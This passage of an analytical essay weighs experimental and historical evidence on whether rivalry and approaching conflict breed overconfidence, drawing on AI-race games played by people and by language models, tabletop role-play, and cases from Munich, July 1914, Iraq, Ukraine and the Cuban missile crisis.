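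This experiment did measure a belief about success, and the players stated it before they had any results to explain away. Some doubt remains about how overconfidence is connected to aggression. Suppose two players both expect to finish 50th. One attacks, ruins her country and finishes 150th, while the other negotiates and finishes 50th. A measure that compares expected with actual ranks would count only the attacker as overconfident, although both players expected the same rank. The finding that high expectations went with poor results avoids this problem, because it uses the original expectations.

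That finding also contrasts with the result in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, where overconfidence helped simulated states. Those states gained partly by joining attacks on a weak neighbour, which the human players may have had fewer chances to do. Whether overconfidence helps probably depends on the rules of the contest.

The war game provides little evidence about whether an approaching war makes people more confident. The players gave their expectations before the first round, when no opponent had threatened them, so the result fits a selection effect in which already confident people start the fights. To test the Rubicon theory, the researchers would have had to ask again when an attack seemed near. They also asked only how well players expected to do compared with others, and a player could expect to finish near the top while still thinking that war would do everyone great harm.

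### Rivalry in auctions

In 2005 Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan used the term competitive arousal for the excitement that rivalry, time pressure and an audience can produce, and argued that it impairs decisions. They studied live and online auctions of painted fibreglass cows that had stood in city streets as public art, and also ran a laboratory auction. Bidders often exceeded limits they had set for themselves. Rivalry seemed to be strongest when few bidders were left.

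A bidder who planned to stop at $1,000 but pays $1,400 has changed how much she will give up to win. She need not have changed her mind about anything else, and she may know that she is overpaying and later regret it. Similarly, a board in a technology race could agree to accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster and then approve a launch at 20 per cent, while judging the risk correctly throughout.

Some bidders may also have had a good reason to bid higher, since other people's bids are evidence that an object will be easy to resell. A rival's eagerness to launch is weaker evidence that a technology is safe, because it also reflects how much the rival wants to win.

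The auctions suggest that a contest against one close rival could be more heated than one against many, even if winning is less likely against many. They also give a reason to write limits down in advance and have someone else enforce them, since the bidders exceeded the limits they had set themselves.

### Safe and unsafe steps in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han designed an experiment on the choice between speed and safety. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed it. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both players secretly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps.

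Unsafe development also earned players more points in the short run. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, she earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

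The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all her earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which she had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on her group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40 per cent risk. Players who tied for first faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

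Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. The experiment supported neither prediction. The table gives the results for the 338 participants in the main regressions, which exclude the first round.

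| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | A winner's risk at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 51% |

People did play unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum was 10 per cent. But the researchers added this group later, after seeing how the others had behaved, and its members differed in other ways. About 69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum. The difference in unsafe play was barely significant at the usual threshold, and it was not significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

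When the data did not support their predictions, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. If a player's own last move had been safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9 in the two fullest regressions. That would raise an even chance of playing unsafe to about 65 per cent.

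The effect was weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair of players its own general level of unsafe play. It narrowly missed statistical significance, with a *p*-value of 0.057 (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). Some of the pattern may therefore come from pairs settling into a shared level of risk rather than from players responding to each other's moves.

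The paper's title puts more emphasis on falling behind, but the evidence that this matters is fragile. When both players had just been safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to play unsafe. The *p*-value was 0.048 in a regression that controlled for her first move and 0.113 in one that didn't. Simpler regressions, which estimated a single effect of position for all players, found no significant effect, and their estimates had the opposite sign. A player's position also depends on her earlier choices, because unsafe moves put players ahead. As the researchers acknowledge, these patterns don't show that one move caused the next.

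### Why unsafe play isn't evidence of overconfidence

Fernández Domingos and Han never asked players how likely they were to win or to suffer a setback. The screen displayed each player's accumulated risk, so players who read it didn't have to guess. The closest question came after the race, when players could write whether they had expected their competitor to be safe or unsafe more often. The paper contains no analysis of the answers, and players might have misremembered their expectations once they knew how the race had gone.

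The rules also gave players who judged the risk accurately good reasons to be unsafe. Under the most dangerous rules in the experiment, the maximum risk was 90 per cent. If a race under those rules lasts nine rounds, two players who are always safe will tie and earn 50 + 9 = 59 each. If one of them plays unsafe once, she wins outright and earns 110.4, with a 10 per cent risk of losing it all. Her expected earnings are then about 99, well above the 59 she would earn by staying safe.

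Her rival starts the last round half a step behind. If both play safe, he loses the race and keeps 8.6 points, but if he alone plays unsafe, he ties and his expected earnings are 54 points. He can't know it is the last round, but the example shows why someone who falls behind might take a risk without misjudging anything.

Some players may still have been overconfident. People who saw a risk of 51 per cent on the screen could have felt lucky, which might explain why raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference. Others may have ignored the number or cared mostly about winning. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that unsafe development can arise "not only because actors underestimate risk", but also because competition changes how worthwhile a risk is. The experiment supports the point about competition better, since it never tested whether anyone underestimated the risk.

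The experiment's rules differ from a race with a dangerous technology in important ways. Only the winner could suffer a setback, and it harmed nobody else. A player who lost had therefore faced no risk from her unsafe moves, and each one had cut her rival's earnings for that round by only 0.4 points. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Players also knew the exact risk, whereas a leader deciding whether a technology is safe has to judge an uncertain one.

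### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported what happened when language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, played the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han were both among the researchers. They compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds:

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
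| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Players who were unsafe about equally often could be following very different rules. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its rival's last move did little to predict its choices, while for people the rival's last move was the best predictor. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe 33 per cent of the time overall, but almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. A player's overall rate also doesn't show whether the player is bold, badly informed or good at arithmetic.

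Pham and colleagues tested how well another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. A player with these weaknesses might take a large risk because it had miscalculated. Supplying the immediate consequences of each move did not reduce the share of unsafe choices, which rose from 52 to 61 per cent, though the margins of error overlapped.

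The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when a model was told that its company's executive liked risk than when it was told that the executive avoided risk. Among the human players, measured taste for risk predicted almost nothing about how they played. The models may have been following the description they were given, so their choices are poor evidence about how a real executive would think.

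Races with three to five copies of a model also show that differences between leaders and those behind can come from selection rather than position. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20 per cent of its choices when leading and 33 per cent when last, consistent with a fear of falling behind. With the boldest descriptions, it was unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suggest that the leaders were ahead because they had already been unsafe more often, and that they continued to be. Likewise, if the leading company in a real race is also the most reckless, it may be ahead because it was reckless.

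Like the human experiment, this one didn't ask players to estimate their chances of winning. Researchers could easily add the question, but a language model's estimate would be hard to interpret if rewording a few words of the instructions could change it as much as the rewording changed the players' choices.

### Role-play with people who know the field

Since 2018, groups have played out the politics of an AI race in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams act as governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. In each turn, teams choose policies and divide their research effort between projects, some of them secret. They aim to build an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team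 deploys one, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

Companies in these games often told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. Many put most of their research into capabilities until late in the game, then rushed to fill the gaps in safety. Several teams often finished in the same final turn, and a single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying.

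No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although in almost all the games the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option of waiting. Ignorance can't easily explain this, because at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Some of them presumably knew they were taking a large risk. But nobody recorded how likely the players thought their systems were to be safe, so we can't distinguish a team that thought the chance was 95 per cent from one that thought it was 30 per cent.

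Role-play is weaker evidence than the paid experiments. Nobody randomly assigned groups to play with or without a close rival, so there is no comparison to show what effect a rival had. The players also had little to lose, whereas a chief executive who causes a disaster may die in it. Some players may have taken risks because it made a better story than waiting. Each game had victory conditions and a last turn, which encourage players to finish the technology before time runs out. Players may also do what they imagine an executive would do, which may differ from what executives do.

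The facilitators also had a lot of influence. They had helped design the game, and they decided what followed from many of the players' actions. Three of them wrote the paper with one outside colleague. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that these roles could push the story in particular directions. They also relied partly on memory, because facilitators had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups came from circles already interested in AI and its risks, so they may have arrived with a shared idea of how a race unfolds.

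The exercise is better at suggesting possibilities than at measuring how common they are. For example, it suggests that people can argue sincerely for safety early in a race and still never be willing to stop. Facilitators could learn more with little extra effort by asking each player, before every turn, to write down privately how likely she thinks she is to win and how likely a deployment is to be safe. If dice determine whether a system is safe, facilitators could compare the second estimate with the actual odds, as long as players write down their estimates before the odds are revealed.

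### Testing the effect of a close rival

None of these experiments varies how close a rival seems and then measures players' estimates of their chances of winning and of avoiding a disaster. An experiment that did both could be fairly simple.

Each participant would receive a virtual device with an unknown chance of failing. The computer would choose that chance at random, with every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, and show her the results of 20 tests. If the device failed four of them, the correct estimate of its chance of failing next time would be (4 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 23 per cent. Unlike the risk displayed in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, she would have to estimate this risk herself, and the researchers would know the right answer.

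She would then privately state four things: her chance of winning, the chance that her device will fail, the highest chance of failure at which she would launch it, and how far she thinks her rival has got. The computer would then tell her truthfully whether the rival is two steps from the finish or ten, a distance set at random, and ask her the same questions again. The rival's device would have its own separate chance of failing, so she could learn nothing about her own device from the rival's progress. She couldn't alter her device between the two sets of questions, so she couldn't change its actual chance of failing by cutting precautions.

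If participants with a close rival lowered their estimates of the chance of failure from 23 to 15 per cent, and those with a distant rival stayed at 23, the close rival would have made them overconfident about safety. If the estimates stayed the same but participants with a close rival were willing to launch at a higher risk, the rival would have changed only how much risk they accepted.

Confidence in winning is harder to interpret, because a close rival really does make winning less likely. Suppose a player learns that her rival is close, which cuts her true chance of winning from 50 per cent to 20, but she lowers her estimate only to 35. She is now overconfident by 15 points, but perhaps only because people are slow to change their minds. Suppose also that similar players learn that their rival is distant, which raises their true chance from 50 per cent to 80, and they raise their estimate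 only to 65. Players are then equally slow to adjust in both directions, and the close rival has had no special effect. The results would support the Rubicon theory only if players with a close rival overestimated their chances by more than players with a distant rival underestimated theirs.

Participants should also have a reason to answer honestly. The researchers could pay £1 minus the square of the error, counting a safe launch as 1 and a failure as 0. A participant who believes her device has a 70 per cent chance of being safe can expect 79p if she says 70 per cent and 75p if she says 90 per cent. To stop her using her answers as insurance against losing the race, the researchers could pay her for either the race or one of her estimates, chosen at random at the end.

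To help explain any effect, half of the participants could plan their launch before answering the second time, while the others did an unrelated task. If a close rival raised confidence mainly by making people plan, the unrelated task should weaken that effect, and planning should raise confidence even when the rival was distant. The researchers could also ask participants to write down their thoughts, as Heckhausen and Gollwitzer did, to see whether news of a close rival makes them stop weighing whether to launch. Another group could face a deadline but no rival, since time pressure alone might make people overconfident.

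For an experiment to resemble a race to deploy dangerous technology, a failed launch should cost every player money, including those who held back. Researchers should also collect estimates from players who decide not to launch, to rule out a selection effect.

Such an experiment would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, the size that Keller and Gollwitzer found for controllable misfortunes. Detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would take nearly 400 per group. Researchers could afford to recruit that many online volunteers but not that many senior engineers, so they might first look for an effect in volunteers and then repeat only the most informative comparison with experts.

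## Confidence on the eve of war

Historians can read what leaders wrote as real wars approached, though they can't assign some leaders a close rival and others a distant one. Johnson and Tierney draw much of their evidence from such records, and argue that confidence rises as fighting nears even though the balance of forces stays much the same. The stable balance matters because generals whose army has just doubled in size would have good reason to feel more confident.

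### Britain and France from Munich to the war

In September 1938 Adolf Hitler threatened to attack Czechoslovakia unless it gave up the Sudetenland, a border region with many German speakers. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, and the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, agreed at Munich to let Germany take the region. A year later, Britain and France went to war with Germany after it invaded Poland.

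British military leaders became much more confident as war with Germany approached. In *The Ultimate Enemy*, a study of British intelligence first published in 1985, Wark (2010) describes the two years before Munich as a time of deep pessimism. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the army, navy and air force, expected a war with Germany to go badly, which strengthened the case for giving Hitler what he wanted. Military confidence grew in 1938 and 1939, as one war scare followed another, but Wark considers it misplaced. Turnover among the chiefs can't explain much of the change, since the army and air force kept the same heads throughout, though the navy had three.

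The timing is consistent with the Rubicon theory. The public was also beginning to think war likely. History of Government's *What's the context* (2019) describes how Hitler's outbursts, his measures against Jews and his treatment of Czechoslovakia alarmed even the most inward-looking people in Britain.

But a British general had forecast before Munich that Britain's position would improve. The National Archives' *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet* reproduces part of a secret note of 20 September 1938 by Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence. Ismay accepted that absorbing Czechoslovakia would make Germany stronger on land, but argued that Britain could greatly improve its defences against air attack, which he considered the worst danger it faced. He concluded that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months. Britain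 declared war just under twelve months later. Anyone who had agreed with Ismay should have been more confident by then, even if they had spent the year expecting peace.

Much of what Ismay hoped for had happened. *Aftermath of Munich* (Grimwood, 1996) reports that by September 1939 British aircraft production matched Germany's, radar covered most of Britain, and the air force had more and better fighters and bombers. According to The Spectator's *1939 Cabinet Papers*, the British government also agreed in 1939 to draw up specific joint plans with France, after earlier staff talks had been half-hearted. But Germany had gained too. Grimwood notes that it seized enough Czech equipment for 15 infantry divisions, that Czech tanks supplied three more armoured divisions in 1940, and that the enlarged Germany was harder to blockade.

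The balance of forces therefore changed, and whether it improved depends on what one counts. Suppose a planner thought that Britain would win if and only if it withstood bombing and France held out on land. In 1938 he might have put the chance that Britain withstood bombing at 50 per cent and the chance that France held out, if Britain did, at 70 per cent, which gives a 35 per cent chance of winning. In 1939 he might have put them at 80 and 50 per cent, which gives 40 per cent. His confidence would have risen a little without any bias, even though he thought the land war looked much worse.

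Some historians think Britain's position had worsened overall. Ferguson (2006), in *The Pity of Peace*, argues that September 1938 was the best moment to confront Hitler, and an article from the International Churchill Society (2015) also holds that Germany was far weaker then. If they are right, British officers went from gloomy to confident while their chances got worse. Some kind of bias would then explain the change better than new information would.

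Ferguson also gives the Royal Air Force's estimates of the tonnage of bombs Germany could drop on England each day. They rose from 150 tons in 1934 to 600 in 1936 and 700 in 1939, with perhaps 3,500 tons on the first day. So the British grew more confident of their own chances even though they feared the German air force more than ever.

In Wark's account, British estimates also tended to follow government policy. They were gloomy while ministers were appeasing Hitler and more optimistic once ministers had decided to resist him. Ministers made that decision public on 31 March 1939, when they guaranteed Poland's independence. Officers may have become confident because they had a war to plan, as the Rubicon theory suggests, or because ministers now wanted more optimistic estimates. Both explanations predict that confidence would rise after the decision.

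How surprising this rise in confidence was depends on what ministers were trying to do at Munich. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that British leaders expected to fight Germany eventually and made concessions to gain time, because they thought rearmament would reverse the military balance by the end of the decade. If so, they were more confident in 1939 because they thought their plan had worked. Grimwood thinks Chamberlain mainly wanted to prevent a war, not postpone one. Historians have not settled the question. Barros, Imlay and colleagues published replies to Ripsman and Levy in *Correspondence* (2009).

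The Munich crisis does not fit the theory easily. In the last week of September 1938, war seemed days away. Londoners dug trenches in the parks and collected gas masks, and the navy mobilised. Chamberlain responded by flying to Munich to make a deal.

French commanders disagreed. The head of the air force, General Joseph Vuillemin, visited Germany that August and returned warning that his own force would last about two weeks. General Maurice Gamelin, who led the army, at first compared an attack on Germany's western defences to the Battle of the Somme. But at a meeting with British ministers in London on 26 September, he sounded readier to attack and stressed that those defences were unfinished. This may be a case of confidence rising as war approached, but Gamelin was also trying to persuade an ally to fight, and France and Czechoslovakia had since called up large numbers of men.

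On 23 August 1939 Daladier asked his military chiefs whether France could go to war over Poland. According to the minutes, Gamelin and the head of the navy said their services were ready, and the air minister said the state of the air force need no longer hold the government back, as it had in 1938. France did have better aircraft by then. But Germany and the Soviet Union were about to sign a non-aggression pact, which removed any hope of Soviet help, and the minutes record less gloom than one might expect. Gamelin later objected that he had meant only that the army was ready to mobilise.

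Reports from the time describe a similar mood among the French public. History News Network's *Misremembering the Fall of France 80 Years Later (Part 2)* cites an American ambassador impressed by the nation's quiet courage and foreign journalists who noticed that almost every reservist reported for duty. They saw no enthusiasm for war and no sense of coming disaster. This is evidence of good morale, but the turnout doesn't show that the reservists expected to win.

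### July 1914

The First World War is Johnson and Tierney's main case. On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Within six weeks, Austria-Hungary and Germany were at war with Serbia, Russia, France and Britain. The great powers had worried for years about one another's strength, yet they began the war with plans that assumed a good deal of success. Johnson writes in *The War Puzzle Revisited* (RSIS, 2023) that every European power showed signs of overconfidence. The evidence that confidence rose during July varies by country.

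The evidence about German leaders' confidence is mixed. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, warned the Kaiser in 1905 that the next war would be long and exhausting. The foreign minister later recalled that in May 1914 Moltke wanted to fight soon because Russia would be too strong in two or three years. Yet in a memorandum of 28 July, Moltke predicted that a general war would ruin the culture of Europe for decades. A diary records the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, calling the crisis a leap in the dark, but historians dispute how faithfully it preserves his words.

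Other Germans were delighted. On 31 July a Bavarian officer visiting the war ministry in Berlin saw beaming faces and people shaking hands in the corridors. The next day, the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain might stay neutral and keep France out of the war, and he wanted to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. He refused to reconsider the plan, as someone in an implemental mindset would, but he was close to despair. The officers may have been smiling from relief that the waiting was over. We can't tell from either episode what chance of victory anyone expected.

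Austria-Hungary fits the theory worst, because its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, became less confident as war came closer. He had been demanding war with Serbia for years, but on the day of the assassination he wrote to the woman he loved that the coming struggle would be hopeless and that the monarchy had to fight it anyway. He thought that Austria-Hungary would have had a strong chance of winning in 1909 and a fair chance in 1913, but that it would now be risking everything. His campaign was still reckless. He sent a large part of the army against Serbia and then had to turn much of it around to face Russia.

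Russian ministers met on 24 July to decide how to respond to Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. According to the finance minister's later account, the war and navy ministers admitted that rearmament was incomplete but saw no reason to avoid a firm stand. This sounds more like accepting a risk than expecting to win. Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled the order that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and reissued it the next day. Johnson suggests that Russia may have had the fewest illusions of any great power. Yet it planned to attack in three directions, adding the third, an advance from Warsaw towards Berlin, only in August. That addition is some of the better evidence for the theory, though the Russians were also responding to French pleas for help.

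French officers had become more confident nearly two years before the crisis of July 1914. During a dispute with Germany over Morocco in 1911, the prime minister, Joseph Caillaux, asked General Joseph Joffre whether France had a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. Joffre said no, and Caillaux decided to negotiate. In September 1912, after drawing closer to Russia and seeing signs of trouble for Austria-Hungary, the French general staff judged that France, Russia and Britain would have the better chance in a war that began in the Balkans. During the July crisis itself, France's president and prime minister spent several days at sea returning from Russia, and a senator had just revealed serious shortages of heavy guns.

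British leaders went to war sombrely. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told Parliament on 3 August that Britain would suffer terribly, but only a little more by fighting than by staying out. Nearly three-quarters of a million British soldiers died. Grey had misjudged how much harm fighting would add, not who would win. Lord Kitchener, who became war secretary two days after the speech, told his colleagues to prepare for a war of at least three years.

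Several of the famous offensives are also weak evidence because their plans predate the July crisis, so the crisis can't have caused them. France adopted its plan in 1913, Germany had been developing its own since before 1906, and Russia had already promised France an early attack on Germany. Johnson and Tierney could reply that many officers had expected war for years, but the moment when war came to seem imminent would then be too vague to test. Decisions made during the crisis, such as the advance from Warsaw, are better evidence.

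### Expecting a long war and fearing a later one

In 1995 the historian Stig Förster argued that the leaders of the German general staff in 1914 feared a war lasting years, contrary to the long-standing schoolbook account that the generals expected to be home by Christmas. Holger Herwig made a similar case in 2002. In 2007 the political scientist Keir Lieber used this research to argue that German leaders went to war knowing that it might be long and bloody.

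This weakens the claim that they were overconfident but doesn't refute it, because a general could expect three years of fighting and still be far too sure of victory. A general who fears a long war may also plan for a short one because he sees no other way to win. Moltke's plan depended on beating France in about six weeks, and the record doesn't show whether he gave it a 70 per cent chance of success or a 30 per cent chance.

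Fear of the future could also explain why Germany took the risk. Suppose Moltke gave Germany a 45 per cent chance of winning in 1914 and a 25 per cent chance in 1917, when Russia would have finished rearming. If he thought war was certain, he would prefer to fight in 1914, even though he expected to lose. He would become more willing to fight as 1917 approached, even if he grew no more confident of winning. He could still have been badly wrong, either because war was not certain or because Russia would not have grown as strong as he feared. These would be mistakes about the future and the rival, so they would count as threat inflation.

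### Polls before two wars with Iraq

Opinion polls have an advantage over generals' letters because pollsters can ask the public similar questions repeatedly as a war approaches. In the autumn of 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, about 60 per cent of Americans polled expected a war with Iraq to be short. On 16 January 1991, the day the American-led bombing began, 83 per cent did, a rise far too large to be sampling error.

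The rise in each person's confidence may have been much smaller. Suppose people say that a war will be short whenever they think it more than 50 per cent likely to be, and that their estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then 60 per cent will say so when the average estimate is about 52.5 per cent, and 83 per cent when it is about 59.5. A 7-point rise in the average estimate would be enough to raise the share from 60 to 83 per cent.

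People also had good reasons to change their minds. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced that he was sending far more troops, and by mid-January the American force in the Gulf had roughly doubled. The United Nations had authorised force, and the coalition had held together. If interviewers were still telephoning on the evening of 16 January, some people would already have heard that the bombing was going well. Those who expected a short war were also right, as the war lasted about six weeks and the ground campaign about 100 hours, so they were not obviously overconfident. Showing that they were right by luck would require evidence that a careful observer in January would have expected a longer war.

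The Iraq War of 2003 is a better example of overconfidence, since the American occupation lasted years and went very badly. Gallup found that about 59 per cent of Americans supported an invasion in late February 2003, and that 72 per cent supported the war shortly after it began in March. However, these figures measure approval, and people often rally behind their government when a war starts. They can support the troops without expecting them to win any sooner. In polls about the war's length, the share of Americans who expected a quick success dropped from about six in ten to just over four in ten within days, as news arrived of casualties and stretched supply lines. If the imminence of war had made people closed-minded, the effect was brief.

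The public's views are a limited guide to the leaders' views because ordinary citizens aren't planning an invasion. They resemble the students in Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's experiment whose minds wandered while they waited for their task. If citizens' confidence rises anyway, something other than an implemental mindset is probably responsible. Leaders' confidence might rise for the same reason, or leaders might raise the public's confidence with confident speeches.

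In October 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, drew up a private list of more than two dozen things that could go wrong in a war with Iraq, including a failure to find weapons of mass destruction and strife among the country's religious and ethnic groups. On 7 February 2003 he said in public that the war might last six days or six weeks and that he doubted it would last six months. He may have become more confident in between, which would fit the theory, or he may have had private doubts throughout. The list shows that he had considered these risks, but it doesn't give probabilities, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

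### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, expecting to take Kyiv quickly, and failed. Johnson regards the war as a clear case of overconfidence. Russia overrated its own forces and its control over events, and underrated Ukraine's resistance, the sanctions that followed and the help Ukraine would get from its allies.

This shows high confidence, but not a rise in confidence. Johnson gives no estimates from different dates, and outsiders have no record of President Vladimir Putin's private forecasts over time. He may have been just as sure of success a year earlier. Johnson's explanation doesn't require a late change either. He argues that people habitually exaggerate threats from others and overrate themselves, so a government can fear its enemies and still be sure of beating them. If both biases are always present, war may begin when fear grows, even if confidence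 stays the same.

Johnson also notes that many outside observers expected Russia to win quickly. Most of them weren't planning an invasion, so an implemental mindset can't explain their error. They may have relied on the same visible facts as the Russians, such as numbers of tanks and aircraft, and given too little weight to Ukrainian morale. Putin's forecast was a terrible mistake, but it may have been less unreasonable on the evidence of February 2022 than it looks now. But his advisers should have known more than foreigners did about the Russian army's faults. If they knew and didn't tell him, filtering would be a better explanation than a change of mindset.

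### How wars select for confidence

Two governments can both become too confident before a war without any bias. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing to the likely result in advance. Part of his answer was that each side has private information about its own strength and determination, which it can't credibly reveal because it has a reason to exaggerate. For example, if one state secretly gains a better weapon and the other secretly gains an ally, each has good reason to think its chances of winning have improved, even though only one can win. In 2016 Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub tested a version of this idea and found that secret alliances made conflict more likely.

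Private information explains why two sides estimate their chances differently better than it explains why their confidence would rise at the last minute. During a crisis, each side learns that the other is willing to fight, which suggests that the other is stronger or more determined than it had seemed. A rational leader should then become less sure of winning. If both sides became more confident in the final days, with no new weapons or allies, that would favour the Rubicon theory over Fearon's account. The evidence from July 1914 shows no general rise in confidence.

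Choosing a plan can also produce overconfidence, an effect the political scientist Dan Altman called the strategist's curse in 2015. Suppose a general has five plans, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and his estimates of those chances are independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On average, he will give the plan that looks best about a 67 per cent chance. His confidence in his best option rises as he considers more plans, so he will be most confident when he settles on one. An implemental mindset should begin at the same moment, so a historian could easily confuse the two effects.

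A larger problem is that Johnson and Tierney look mainly at wars. Suppose that each side's confidence rises in half of all crises and falls in the other half, purely by chance, and that war breaks out only when confidence has risen on both sides. Of 100 crises, about 25 will end in war. A historian who studied those 25 would find rising confidence before every one of them and might conclude that the approach of war had caused it. Studying the crises that ended peacefully would correct this impression, but historians write fewer books about them.

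The broadest historical claim has the same weakness. Johnson quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who found some false optimism about relative power before every major war since 1740. Knowing whether optimism helps to cause wars would also require knowing how often it appears in crises that end peacefully. The finding also concerns how high confidence was, not whether it rose. No study appears to have followed leaders' private estimates through a large sample of crises, including peaceful ones. Such a study would have to use something other than leaders' confidence to date when war came to seem imminent, such as a mobilisation order or the evacuation of an embassy. Otherwise a historian might use the change in confidence to date the moment that is supposed to explain it.

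### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and the United States and the Soviet Union were close to war for nearly two weeks. President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings with his advisers, so historians know much more about the group's private reasoning than about that of the leaders of 1914.

On 16 October 1962, the first day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy leaned towards bombing the Soviet missiles. He became more cautious as he learned more. On 21 October the general who would have led the air strike told him it was not certain to destroy every missile, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. His advisers planned to attack an anti-aircraft site if the Soviets shot down an American plane. When a missile brought one down on 27 October and killed its pilot, Kennedy held back. That night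 he had his brother Robert privately promise the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy later said the chance of war had been between one in three and even.

Planning an attack didn't commit Kennedy to it. Johnson and Tierney could say he never crossed the Rubicon, because he always thought he could still avoid war. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If whether a leader crossed the Rubicon is judged by whether he became reckless or cautious, no crisis could count against the theory. A fair test would need evidence from before the outcome of whether a leader thought war was avoidable.

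Fear of nuclear war is another possible explanation. A general in 1914 could imagine a victory worth having, but Kennedy knew that a full nuclear war might kill tens of millions of Americans, whoever won. Imminent danger may make leaders more careful if they expect to suffer from it too. In that respect, a developer who thinks an accident could kill everyone may be more like Kennedy than Conrad.

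Some of Kennedy's military advisers didn't become cautious. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told him on 19 October that the Soviets probably wouldn't retaliate for an attack on Cuba if Kennedy stood firm over Berlin. His confidence was dangerous, because Khrushchev had nuclear weapons in Cuba that the Americans didn't know about. LeMay had favoured aggressive policies for years, so his confidence probably didn't depend on the crisis.

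Fidel Castro seems to have been the most certain of the three national leaders that war was coming. On the night of 26 October, he wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within one to three days. He urged the Soviet Union to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded Cuba. His belief that war was imminent made him bolder, but it didn't make him think he would win. He said decades later that he had expected Cuba to be completely destroyed.

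## Past races to build or deploy dangerous technology

A secret laboratory is harder to spot than troops preparing for war, so people can spend years racing against a rival that doesn't exist. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield argues that the United States did this twice, first with the atomic bomb and then with long-range missiles. He wrote the essay as a warning to people working on AI and relied mainly on two books. Archives and participants' own accounts support his main claim but not all of his details.

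Overestimating a rival in this way is threat inflation. It is almost the opposite of overconfidence in winning, because someone who overrates a rival should underrate her own chance of coming first. To find out whether a race also made people overconfident, one has to ask whether the rival really was close, whether decision-makers' errors concerned winning, safety or the rival, what they estimated before and after they came to believe they were in a race, and what they did if that belief proved false.

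### The atomic bomb

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. In its peak year, the programme used 0.4 per cent of the country's output, according to Belfield.

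In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be ready in 1944. That summer the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943.

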